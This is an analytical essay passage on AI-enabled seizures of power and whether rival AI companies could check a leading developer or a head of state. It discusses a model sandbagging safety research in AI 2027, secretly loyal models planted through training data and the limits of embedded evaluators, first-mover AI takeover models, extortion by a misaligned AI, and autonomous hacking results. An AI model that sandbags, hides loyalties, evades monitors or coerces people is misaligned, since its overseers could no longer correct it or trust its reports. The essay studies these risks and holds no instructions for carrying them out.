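A government that seizes a data centre might not get the people who know how to use it, because the researchers could resign, work slowly or go to court. In *AI 2027*, the White House wants to replace OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after intense protests by employees. The later merger goes smoothly because the competitors' leaders cooperate.

This protection gets weaker as AI takes over the research. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a leader may soon be able to run a captured data centre with its own AI and a few technicians. Staff also matter much less if the leader only wants to neutralize a competitor, because even loyal and brilliant researchers can't train a frontier model without chips. The leader might also win some of them over by offering access to the best AI in the country.

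Rivals who expected a seizure could prepare for it. A model's weights are a computer file, so a company could hide copies, give them to trusted organisations or publish them. It could also spread its chips over many sites. Even the cooperative merger in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain only 50% of the world's compute, out of the about 70% that American companies start with. The other 20% is in small clusters, does critical work or is too hard to move and secure.

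Hidden weights would be useful only for a while. A copy needs chips to run on, and large data centres are hard to hide. The copy also stops improving while the leader's AI keeps getting better. At one stage of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a model hidden in the spring could be badly out of date by the summer. If the weights are published, the leader can download them too. Sending them abroad might break export or security laws, which would give the government a lawful reason to act against the company.

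An older model might still help expose a plot. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's previous model helps catch its successor deliberately doing poor work on safety research. It adds random noise to copies of the new model, and they do better on some of the tasks, which suggests that the new model had been using part of its ability to underperform. But OpenBrain's researchers had the new model on their own machines, while a rival with an old copy in a secret data centre would first have to get hold of the leader's model. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught the new model.

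Katzke and Futerman think a country is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage through many small improvements, because other countries would see who was winning and intervene, and because the technology would spread. Both could also happen within a country, which is another reason to doubt that a leader could remove all its rivals. Researchers change employers, competitors study one another's products, and a company whose share of the chips rises every quarter can't easily hide it.

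Domestic rivals may have no obvious moment to intervene. A country that sees a foreign enemy approaching superintelligence can treat it as a military threat. A company that loses chips, contracts and staff to a competitor has suffered ordinary business losses, and it can't attack the competitor's data centres without committing a crime. It can complain to regulators or sue, but if the head of state supports the competitor, the regulators may do the same, and a court may not rule until the competitor already has the compute.

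## The case that several rivals bring dangers of their own

The first two views disagree about whether rivals would survive, but both assume the public would be safer if they did. A third view is that the public might be no safer even if rivals survived. Competing companies may build AI too fast to make it safe, and each extra developer adds another chance of failure. If many people have strong AI, smaller groups may be able to attempt a coup. Rivals who can't defeat one another might also decide to rule together.

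### Racing

Suppose a company finds that its newest model sometimes hides what it is doing, and the safety team asks for four months to find out why. The company can wait and keep its lead if the nearest competitor is a year behind, but if the competitor is two months behind, waiting means losing the lead, perhaps to a company that would skip the investigation. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives this pressure as the main reason someone might not want a competitive market in AGI.

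Racing can also weaken a company's defences against its own leaders. Forethought notes that a chief executive may find it easier to justify leaving out checks and balances when competition is fierce. Competition may therefore make secret loyalties easier to plant, even though it also gives outsiders a reason to look for them.

A rival has to be close behind the leader to restrain it, but a close rival also makes the leader afraid to slow down. Forethought's idea of making the leader sell fairly recent models to its competitors has the same drawback, because it would leave the leader less time for safety.

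Forethought replies that competition can also encourage safety. Companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, or build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which systems are safer. A government could also require every company to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Merging the projects might not end the race, because China might speed up in response, and pausing would be politically hard for a project created to beat China.

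Aaron Scher, who criticised the paper in an online discussion, doubts that customers would reward safety. He guesses that fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned, meaning that it did what its developers intended. The reply was that customers often trust experts and have a selfish reason to avoid an AI that might betray them. But a later commenter supported Scher, pointing out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable.

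In a reply, someone who appears to be one of Forethought's two authors accepted this and added that other conversations had made them more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

### More chances to fail

Scher compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned, with aims their developers never intended. Each additional project is another draw. If, for illustration, each project independently had a 5% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance of getting at least one would be about 14% with three projects and 26% with six. But companies use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake. Extra projects would then add less risk than this, but also less protection.

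The argument depends on one misaligned system being able to do terrible harm even if aligned ones exist. Scher thinks it could, because attacking people is easier than defending them. People die easily, and an AI that could credibly threaten their families might gain control by extortion. An aligned system that arrived three months earlier might not help much. Scher would prefer a tightly controlled process in which researchers inspect each new system, use the aligned ones for safety research, and build the next one only when they are confident about it.

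On the other hand, one good project could make the others safer. It might discover how to align very capable AI and share the method (75%), prove that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power (30%), or show that a careful company can still make money (20%). The percentages are Scher's estimates of the chance that each development would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe if it happened. But Scher didn't expect companies to share valuable secrets with competitors.

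Forethought's side of the discussion compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project leaves a 60% chance that nobody has an aligned system. The five projects include three dangerous systems, but also two that could help expose or contain them. The participant who favored having several projects thought that one good project would outweigh the bad ones for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

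Neither side's argument settles who should control an aligned system. Someone trying to seize sole power would want AI that reliably follows orders, so a single project that solved alignment perfectly could make a coup easier.

### Strong AI in more hands

A small group can do more damage if it has AI that attacks computer networks. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could find and exploit software flaws by itself. A few plotters with a model like this might shut down communications during a disputed election. They wouldn't need the best AI in the country if their targets had old defences.

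Anthropic therefore limited Mythos to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners include Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic has said defending the world's infrastructure might take years, but open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones that the defenders may not have long.

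Limiting access is also dangerous, because it lets a private company decide who can prepare for an attack. Anthropic may have chosen sensibly who gets access, but no public rules govern the choice. A bank with access could end up better protected than a legislature without it. Plotters would also have a reason to infiltrate or threaten the company.

Strong AI could also spread through theft. Scher supposes that attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If they had to divide their efforts among three projects, the chance might fall to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 70%. Scher made up these numbers to show how the weakest company could undo the others' precautions.

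Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. It might also have more employees, any of whom could be a spy. For example, three laboratories with 100 employees each could become a national project with 1,000. One author expected that the American government could strongly protect between two and five projects.

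But the number of developers and the number of users are separate choices. Three companies could restrict their hacking tools to trusted defenders, and a single company could publish its weights for anyone to download. When a critic objected that nobody would want other weapons of mass destruction in many hands, Forethought agreed, but asked whether regulation and good security could restrict the dangerous technologies without restricting the number of projects. If they can, the danger from small groups is a reason to control particular abilities, but a weak reason to have only one developer.

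A group that can disrupt a country for a day can't necessarily rule it, because ruling requires people or machines that will keep carrying out the group's orders. The greater danger may be that the group helps someone who already has troops, or gives a head of state an excuse for emergency powers.

### Rule by a few

Rivals might stop any one of them from taking sole power and still shut out everyone else. For example, a president and the heads of three AI companies might each be strong enough to block the others but too weak to defeat them. They could fight, or they could agree that the president will leave the companies alone, the companies will refuse to serve the president's opponents, and nobody outside the group will get the best models. Each could still check the other three, but voters could no longer remove any of them. The merged committee in *AI 2027* is a milder version of this,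 since it still gives both major parties equal access to the AI before an election.

Rivals might collude without discussing it. A commenter on Forethought's paper imagined five equally advanced companies deciding whether to sell access to their newest models. Setting up the service costs $10 million. A company that sells alone earns $100 million, but if several sell, competition pushes the price down until they earn almost nothing and lose their $10 million. Each company would most like to be the only seller, but would rather nobody sold than several did. All five might therefore keep their models to themselves and punish any company that sold access.

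The commenter thought this unlikely, and Forethought was also sceptical. Any company could start selling at any time, and all of them need revenue eventually. Punishing the first seller is also expensive in the example, because each company that enters the market to undercut it loses $10 million.

Rivals might collude more reliably to hold political power than to make a profit. If opponents with good AI could bring down the whole group, every member would have a reason not to supply them, even at a high price. Competition law might not help much, since it is hard to prosecute companies that cooperate without an explicit agreement. But members would still worry about being cheated, and one who expected to lose might ask the public or the legislature for help. The group could also collapse if some members could gain by forcing out the rest.

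Having more rivals would make this kind of deal harder but could make racing worse. Cooperation on safety involves a similar trade-off. One of Forethought's commenters liked a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a coalition that would coordinate the development of several AGIs, for example by training them at the same time on separate clusters of chips. That could reduce racing without creating a single project. But companies that learned to monitor one another and keep to a joint schedule would also have much of what they needed to rule together.

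### A single project that only trains models

One way to stop the racing is to have a single project and strictly limit what it may do. Forethought's paper suggests this briefly, and a comment on the paper gives more detail. The project would do pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, and would test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. It couldn't sell anything, and more than five private companies would turn the models into products. No other American company could increase its pre-training compute, so none could race the project.

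The companies would be a useful check on the project's director, because they would know the models well and might find a secret loyalty in them. But all their products would come from the same original model and could share the same loyalty. The companies would also depend on the director for the next model. The plan lets the project build AI agents for its own research, so the director would have a large AI workforce despite the ban on products. According to the comment, somebody still has to work out whether limits like these would hold.

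Government monitors could stop a disloyal director. But if the president and the director worked together, no other organisation in the country would be allowed to train a comparable model. Allowing only one project does make it easier to halt AI development, since a legislature would have only one to shut down, if someone would still enforce its order.

### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom would keep AI development in private companies, open them to investors worldwide, and have the host government set safety rules. The investors could include ordinary people, pension funds and foreign states. He says this is basically the status quo, or at least partly resembles it, and that he isn't highly confident in the approach.

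Bostrom hopes that having a shareholder-owned company develop advanced AI would create a "dual veto", with both the company and the government holding real power. Influential shareholders would oppose a president who tried to seize the company, and the company would still have to obey the law. Fewer outsiders would watch a secret national project. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

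Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one company or several, but the difference matters a great deal to the risk of a coup. With one company, the government might restrict competitors' access to chips and waive competition law so that the company could buy those competitors. Only its board, its shareholders and the government could then restrain its chief executive.

Shareholders might not restrain the chief executive much. Bostrom describes three types of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders could hold some of the 1,000-vote type. If founders held 1% of the shares, all of that type, and every other share carried one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like voting power to be widely spread, but founders have an obvious reason to want it concentrated in their own hands.

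Investors might not restrain a president either, because they want to protect their money and a president could promise to do that. As stronger safeguards, Bostrom proposes putting some of the company's data centres in other countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that enough of them acting together could switch off the American data centres. He also expects that very fast progress would require an unusually close relationship between the company and the US government, perhaps with officials working inside the company. That could leave the two too close to veto each other.

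*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* lists the objection that even the United States may be unable to promise convincingly not to nationalize the AI companies. Bostrom replies that this affects whether anyone will adopt the open investment model, not whether the model is desirable, and that investors still trust America enough to buy its bonds. But the model can check a president only if the promise is hard to break. If the model included several companies, it would at least preserve some domestic rivals, along with the race between them.

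### The dispute over public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. After some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wants the government to take them and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, which he says the people must win, and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

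Confiscation would end a company leader's hopes of seizing power. But the president exercises the powers in the Defense Production Act, so a president who wanted sole power could use the Act to take control of every leading company at once. Ackerman objects to the AI industry embedding itself in the security state, and confiscation could embed it further unless Congress created an owner that the president couldn't command.

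*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the senator's bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a fund under an independent commission. Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion. The companies could remain separate, but one fund might have a decisive vote in all of them. Whether the commission could resist a president would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its members.

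Donald Trump has also shown interest in federal stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026). In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) think critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. But if the administration itself held the shares, the companies would become less independent of a president they might one day have to resist.

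Adam Thierer rejects all these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He counts both full government ownership and partial government stakes as nationalization, and warns that officials would choose which companies and technical ideas to support. He thinks this would damage competition, innovation and free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

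Thierer's approach would leave the president with fewer ways to command the companies, though the Pentagon was able to punish Anthropic without owning any of it. The approach is less useful against the head of a company with a long lead, whom ordinary regulators might be too slow or too poorly equipped to stop. Ackerman, who mainly fears the owners, would give officials more freedom, while Thierer, who mainly fears the officials, would give more to the owners.

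### The facts in dispute

How far the leader is ahead of its rivals matters to all three views. Under the first view, the lead will probably stay small, and under the second, it will probably grow. A small lead would make racing and joint rule more likely, while a large one would give the leader more time to work on safety but also more freedom to seize power.

The three views also differ on whether the weaker rivals would unite. The first holds only if they act together against the strongest. On the second, the leader could win them over with rewards or defeat them one at a time. On the third, they might cooperate very well, but against everyone else rather than against the leader.

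Dividing armed force among rivals could make a coup harder, because a plotter would have to defeat or win over several forces instead of one. But the other forces might stand aside once the plotter seemed certain to win. Division could also give more people the means to attempt a coup, or turn a failed coup into a civil war.

Finally, the rivals may be less independent of the state than they look. A single project or public ownership would leave even fewer holders able to oppose a president, so supporters of these plans need to show that someone outside the government could still stop him.

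## How large and how hidden a lead would make rivals powerless

A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor may have slightly better AI or overwhelmingly better AI, depending on how fast the technology is improving. Simple arithmetic shows how much that speed matters, though the inputs are illustrative because nobody can yet measure on a single scale how much useful work a company's AI does.

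### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling, which makes the leader's AI 1.41 times as capable as the follower's. The follower would lose some customers, but it could still look for hidden loyalties in the leader's models and defend its own networks.

Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to do the company's research, and research runs ten times faster from that day. Capability then doubles every 18 days. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader's AI has gone through five doublings and is 32 times as capable as the follower's, although the companies are still only three months apart.

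Once the follower speeds up too, the ratio stays at 32 for as long as both companies double every 18 days. It falls when the leader slows down, perhaps because it has used up the easy discoveries or can't get more chips. If the leader's fast period lasts six months, the ratio rises from 1.41 to 32 in the first three months and stays there for the next three. By the end of the ninth month, the follower has finished its own fast period and the ratio is back at 1.41. The leader is more than ten times as capable for about five of those nine months. A leader who wanted to seize power would have to do so in those five months, or use them to keep the follower from catching up.

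The follower does much better if it can buy the leader's research AI on the first day. Both companies then speed up together, and the ratio never rises above 1.41. The follower's lag in time also shrinks, because the half-doubling between them now takes only nine days. Forethought's proposal to make a leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best would have roughly this effect, if the leader had to include its research AI.

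These numbers depend heavily on the growth rate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that effective compute for training was growing more than tenfold a year, and that improvements made after training brought the total to about thirtyfold. At thirtyfold a year, a three-month lead would give the leader 2.3 times its rival's effective compute. If the same growth happened ten times as fast, the ratio would be about 4,900. But a model trained with twice the effective compute isn't twice as useful, so these ratios overstate the leader's practical advantage.

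Progress in late 2026 had sped up by much less than tenfold. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. If the leader in the example doubled its pace three months before the follower did, the ratio would reach 2.

Courts, legislatures and voters wouldn't speed up along with the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also note that in 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, despite efforts to hurry. If AI research ran ten times faster, a legislature that took a month to arrange a hearing on an AI company would be asking about systems that were out of date by what is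 now ten months of progress.

### How strongly superiority decides a contest

A company whose AI is 1.41 times as capable as a rival's won't necessarily defeat it. Economists who study conflict describe the link between strength and victory with a contest success function. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, gives the most common version:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here p is the leader's chance of winning, x is the leader's strength, y is the opponent's strength, and m measures how much relative strength affects the outcome. When m is close to zero, each side has a nearly even chance of winning, however unequal their strengths, and when m is large, the stronger side nearly always wins.

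The table applies this to a leader who is three months ahead, assuming that each rival has a strength of 1 and that three rivals who pool their efforts have a strength of 3.

| Opponent and m | Ordinary pace (ratio 1.41) | Leader at twice the pace (ratio 2) | Leader at ten times the pace (ratio 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, m = 1 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Three pooled rivals, m = 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
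| One rival, m = 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | Nearly 1 |
| Three pooled rivals, m = 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | Nearly 1 |

A higher m helps a leader who faces its rivals one at a time but hurts one who faces them together. At the ordinary pace, raising m from 1 to 4 increases the leader's chance of beating one rival from 0.59 to 0.80, but cuts its chance against three from 0.32 to 0.05. Whatever the value of m, a leader has an even chance against three pooled rivals when it is three times as strong as each of them. That requires a lead of nine and a half months at the ordinary pace, or about four weeks if capability doubles every 18 days. If the leader were 32 times as strong as each rival, more than 32 of them would have to unite before it became more likely to lose than to win.

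These figures may overstate the rivals' power. They assume that the three would cooperate, and that three weaker AI systems add up to one that is three times as strong. The second assumption is reasonable for work that many copies can share, such as searching a large amount of code for flaws. It is poor for a problem that only the best system can solve, just as three average chess players can't beat a grandmaster by consulting one another.

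Nobody has estimated m for a struggle between holders of AI, and it probably varies with the method they use. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher in the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, than in medieval European wars fought by feudal levies. It is presumably low in a lawsuit or an election campaign, since judges and voters often decide against the richer side, and it may be high in an attack on a competitor's computers.

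Skaperdas also shows that rivals choose how strong to be. In the simplest model, two sides divide their resources between weapons and useful goods, and the winner takes all the goods. If the two sides are equal and m is 1, each spends half its resources on weapons. If m is 4, each spends four fifths. The side that is better at producing useful goods arms less, because it gives up more goods by arming. If one side is twice as productive and m is 1, the less productive side ends up with 1.41 times the weapons and a 59% chance of winning. Skaperdas warns against taking this result literally, because it depends on the details of the model. But a company with many paying customers does lose revenue when it moves chips to defence, while a secret government project has no customers to lose. So the country's most commercially successful AI company might be a weaker opponent than one would expect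 from the quality of its AI models.

The value of p can also describe how two sides would split things in a bargain. Fighting is destructive and most people dislike large risks, so both sides often do better by dividing things according to their chances of winning. If fighting would destroy a quarter of everything, a leader with a 59% chance of victory could expect 44% of the original total from a fight and 59% from a deal. The deal would leave the rival with a lot of power. A leader with a 97% chance could offer 3%, and the rival might accept. Its directors would keep their titles and some of their money, but they could no longer check anyone's power.

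### When rivalry lasts

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) examined when competitors can coexist with no authority above them. The examples in a version published as a book chapter include Prohibition-era gangs in Chicago and gold miners fending off claim jumpers in California. Such an arrangement lasts only if extra effort put into fighting brings strongly diminishing returns, meaning m is low enough, and every competitor earns enough to survive. Otherwise it can give way to a scramble in which nobody holds on to anything, or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

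AI companies don't usually live in this kind of anarchy, because courts and police stop them from attacking one another. The two conditions matter if a would-be sole ruler has already made courts and police ineffective, but both are doubtful in that case. Cyberattacks could make m high, and OpenAI and Anthropic might not survive for long if investors stopped paying for their rented compute. The stronger companies or the state could then take over the weaker ones.

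Hirshleifer's model does not specify how quickly a small advantage builds up. Papazyan (2026) models competitors who accumulate power over generations, where having power improves their chances in later conflicts over resources. In large societies where nothing restrains this competition, power generally ends up with a few people. An AI company that uses its lead to buy chips, then uses those chips to extend its lead, could go through the same process within a few years.

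The formula itself might also overstate the chances of a follower who keeps pace. In an earlier paper, Hirshleifer pointed out that success could depend on the difference between the two sides' strengths rather than their ratio, in which case a follower could lose even while keeping pace. Under the logistic curve, a common formula of this kind, a leader with a strength of 1.41 against a follower's 1 has a 0.60 chance of winning. If both strengths double every six months, they reach 22.6 and 16 after two years. The follower is still three months behind and the ratio is still 1.41, but the leader's chance of winning is now 0.999.

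It isn't clear which formula suits AI better. The ratio seems right if the two sides use their abilities to cancel each other out, as when one company's AI hides a flaw and another's searches for it. The difference seems right if a large enough surplus of ability can do a fixed amount of damage.

### Whether the leader has time to attack

Contest success functions compare the two sides at a single moment, but a leader may also win by moving first. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this in a draft on whether one superintelligent AI or several would dominate the world. In their model, two AI systems develop one after the other. The first tries to disable the second as soon as it can, and the second tries to build a defence. The first ends up alone if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the lag between the two systems plus the time the second needs to prepare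 its defence.

If the follower lags by three months and needs one month to defend itself, any attack that takes less than four months succeeds. So the follower is at a disadvantage even if defending is much quicker than attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and an attack to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as the attack. With the probabilities they assign to that view, the chance that a single AI dominates is at least 92%.

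In this model, it doesn't matter how long an AI takes to develop from its first appearance to the point where it can attack, as long as both systems take the same time. Faster research can still help the leader by shortening the preparations for an attack. If AI cuts them from a year to a week while the follower remains three months behind, the follower has no chance to respond.

The model is about AI systems pursuing their own goals, so it needs adjusting for people who use AI to take over a country. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that an undefended victim always loses, that the loss is permanent, and that the second system can't start defending itself until it has become as capable as the first was. Domestic rivals can start much earlier. Even without frontier AI, an army can teach its officers to confirm unusual orders in person, and a company can keep copies of its weights offline.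 Sabotage might take only days, but buying competitors and lobbying for new rules would take years, so a follower three months behind would usually have time to respond to those slower methods, though it might not see the danger.

### The gaps in late 2026

The best public measure of the distance between companies is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. If capability doubled every six months, as in the example, that lead would make Anthropic's model about 1.6 times as capable as OpenAI's.

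The lead lasted eight days after Anthropic released the model. On November 17, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was tied for first on the index. A second index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Astra three points behind Fable, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Even eight days probably overstates how far behind OpenAI was. British government testers were already working with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10, the day after Fable 5.2 came out. Both companies must have had their new models at about the same time, and most of the apparent four-month lead came from comparing Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's previous one.

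The index is also imprecise. For several earlier models, Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals are between three and seven points wide, so a five-point lead could be partly measurement error. Converting a lead into months also depends on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI found that the top score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. If progress sped up again, the same five points would represent fewer months.

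A company might lead the index without having machines that could replace officials and soldiers. Hong tested six models, including the two leaders, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At the ordinary pace of the example, a state government or newspaper using an open model would face a ratio of about 1.6, before counting the leader's extra chips. At ten times that pace, the same four-month lag would give a ratio of about 100. Open models are therefore a useful fallback at the ordinary pace but a poor one during a rapid acceleration, unless their makers accelerate too.

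At the end of 2025, compute was spread fairly evenly among the top companies. Epoch's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about 1.4 times as much as Anthropic and 28% of the total for the five laboratories Epoch covered. If compute alone decided the outcome, OpenAI's chance of beating the other four combined would be 0.28 with m = 1 and 0.02 with m = 4. A government could reverse these odds much faster than research could by giving one company the others' data centres.

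### How a small gap can cross a threshold

Average scores can hide sudden changes in what a model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example in December 2026. It had taken five months to design, build and secure a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that defends computer networks, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

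OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network. Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The head of AISI had expected the network to resist takeover for much longer.

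A different test of the same two generations shows a more gradual improvement than the previous one, in which GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 difficult hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, about two and a half times as many.

An attack with many steps can easily produce a jump like this, because one failure may end it. If any failure would end a 20-step attack, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the attack from 12% to 82%. In the contest success function, this would correspond to a high m. If a leader had crossed this sort of threshold and its rivals' defences hadn't improved, it wouldn't need AI 32 times as capable as theirs to break into their networks.

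Crossing the threshold also quickly became cheap. Constantin gives a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, against $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower price, attacking a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000. A holder with a tenth of the leader's compute could afford that, so having more chips would matter less than having a model past the threshold.

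Competitors may reach the same capability soon afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, in which it attacked a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI concluded that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. AISI hasn't yet reported how other companies' models do on Zero Energy. If Anthropic's and Google's models can also take it over, OpenAI has no special power over its rivals here, and all three companies could use their models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

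The Zero Energy results also don't show that these models could carry out a coup. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking with them, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A rival laboratory or an army would have people watching for intruders, and some military networks are not connected to the internet. An attacker who got in would still have to turn access to computers into control over people.

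### Models that the public can't see

Epoch's index ranks models that people outside the companies can test, so it can't rule out a large private lead. There is public evidence that stronger models exist than the ones it ranks. In early November 2026, a startup's research system settled a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of its run. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that the system used an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic therefore wasn't hiding the model from everyone, but its competitors couldn't buy it.

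A company can also release a model while withholding some of its capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. There are good reasons for this arrangement, but a rival who tests Fable may learn little about what Anthropic's leaders could do to the rival's networks.

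A hidden lead is more dangerous than a visible one of the same size, because rivals don't know that they need to prepare. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, both systems know which of them came first. If the follower doesn't know, it has to find out before it starts building a defence, which gives the leader more time to attack. Suppose the follower is three months behind, needs two months to discover this and then takes one month to build a defence. The leader has six months to attack, instead of the four it would have if the follower had known from the start.

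Secrecy would also keep followers from using the leader's AI to speed up their own research. In the example of the two companies, this would raise the ratio from 1.41 to 32. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have a growing incentive to hold back their best systems, because the scarcest and most valuable work these systems can do is AI research. The company furthest ahead gains the most from keeping its AI for this purpose. Revenue from customers is a reason to release the systems, but a company with enough investment or government funding could do without it for a while.

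A large lead is hard to hide completely, since surprising results such as the quantum proof attract attention. A plotter also has a reason to reveal the lead eventually, because it can't make rivals give up if they don't know about it. A careful plotter would probably keep the lead secret while preparing and make it obvious on the day of the coup.

Every leading company has unreleased models, so hidden advantages may partly cancel out. But each company has to guess what the others have. A company that overestimates its rivals may race harder or try to seize power first out of fear, while underestimating them may leave it undefended.

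Disclosure rules could reduce this guesswork. Stix and colleagues looked at more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could be read to cover a company's internal use of AI. They propose that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do and how they use them, possibly in exchange for energy and better security. These disclosures would help the government stop a chief executive from seizing power, but a president planning to seize power could use them to choose which company to take over.

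### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two of the three leading companies now let outsiders see some of what they keep private. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose evaluators Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

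These evaluators have a good chance of noticing a large hidden lead. They can see, or ask about, models that competitors can't buy, and they know what the best public models can do. METR has already published an awkward fact about a leading company. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts its report on the acceleration of AI research among the week's three big stories. Competitors and legislators could use reports like this to judge how much time they have left.

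A planned seizure of power would be much harder to see than a lead. A chief executive who wanted the next model to be secretly loyal to him might need only a small change to its training data. Six people with broad access would have a far better chance of finding that change than a competitor who could only question the finished model. But they would have to look in the right place, and the company's AI systems might produce more code and data in a day than they could read in a year. They could use AI to help them search, but if the company supplied it, it might have the same hidden loyalty.

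The chief executive could also keep the work outside the evaluators' agreed scope. Ending their access altogether would warn others, as long as the evaluators could say publicly that it had happened. The evaluators can't stop a training run or arrest anyone, so they depend on directors, employees, competitors and officials to act on the warning.

Delays in publication matter more as research gets faster. At the ordinary pace in the example, the leading company's AI becomes about 12% more capable during the month it takes to approve a report. At ten times that pace, it becomes more than three times as capable, so the published report would describe a much weaker system than the one the company was using.

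The evaluators would be least able to see a plot by a president or a general. Once a company has installed a model on a classified military network, the user can adapt the model and give it orders that nobody at the company sees. METR's staff at Anthropic might correctly find nothing wrong with the model, because the danger would come from a commander who had told an honest and obedient system to follow only his orders.

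## Whether rivals would unite against the strongest

A warning about a plot is only useful if somebody acts on it. Each weaker holder can join the others against the strongest, side with the strongest in return for a share of power, or wait and hope others take the risk. Scholars of international relations call the first choice balancing and the second bandwagoning. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. An AI company balances internally when it buys more chips, and externally when it helps an army test a competitor's model.

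### The temptation to wait

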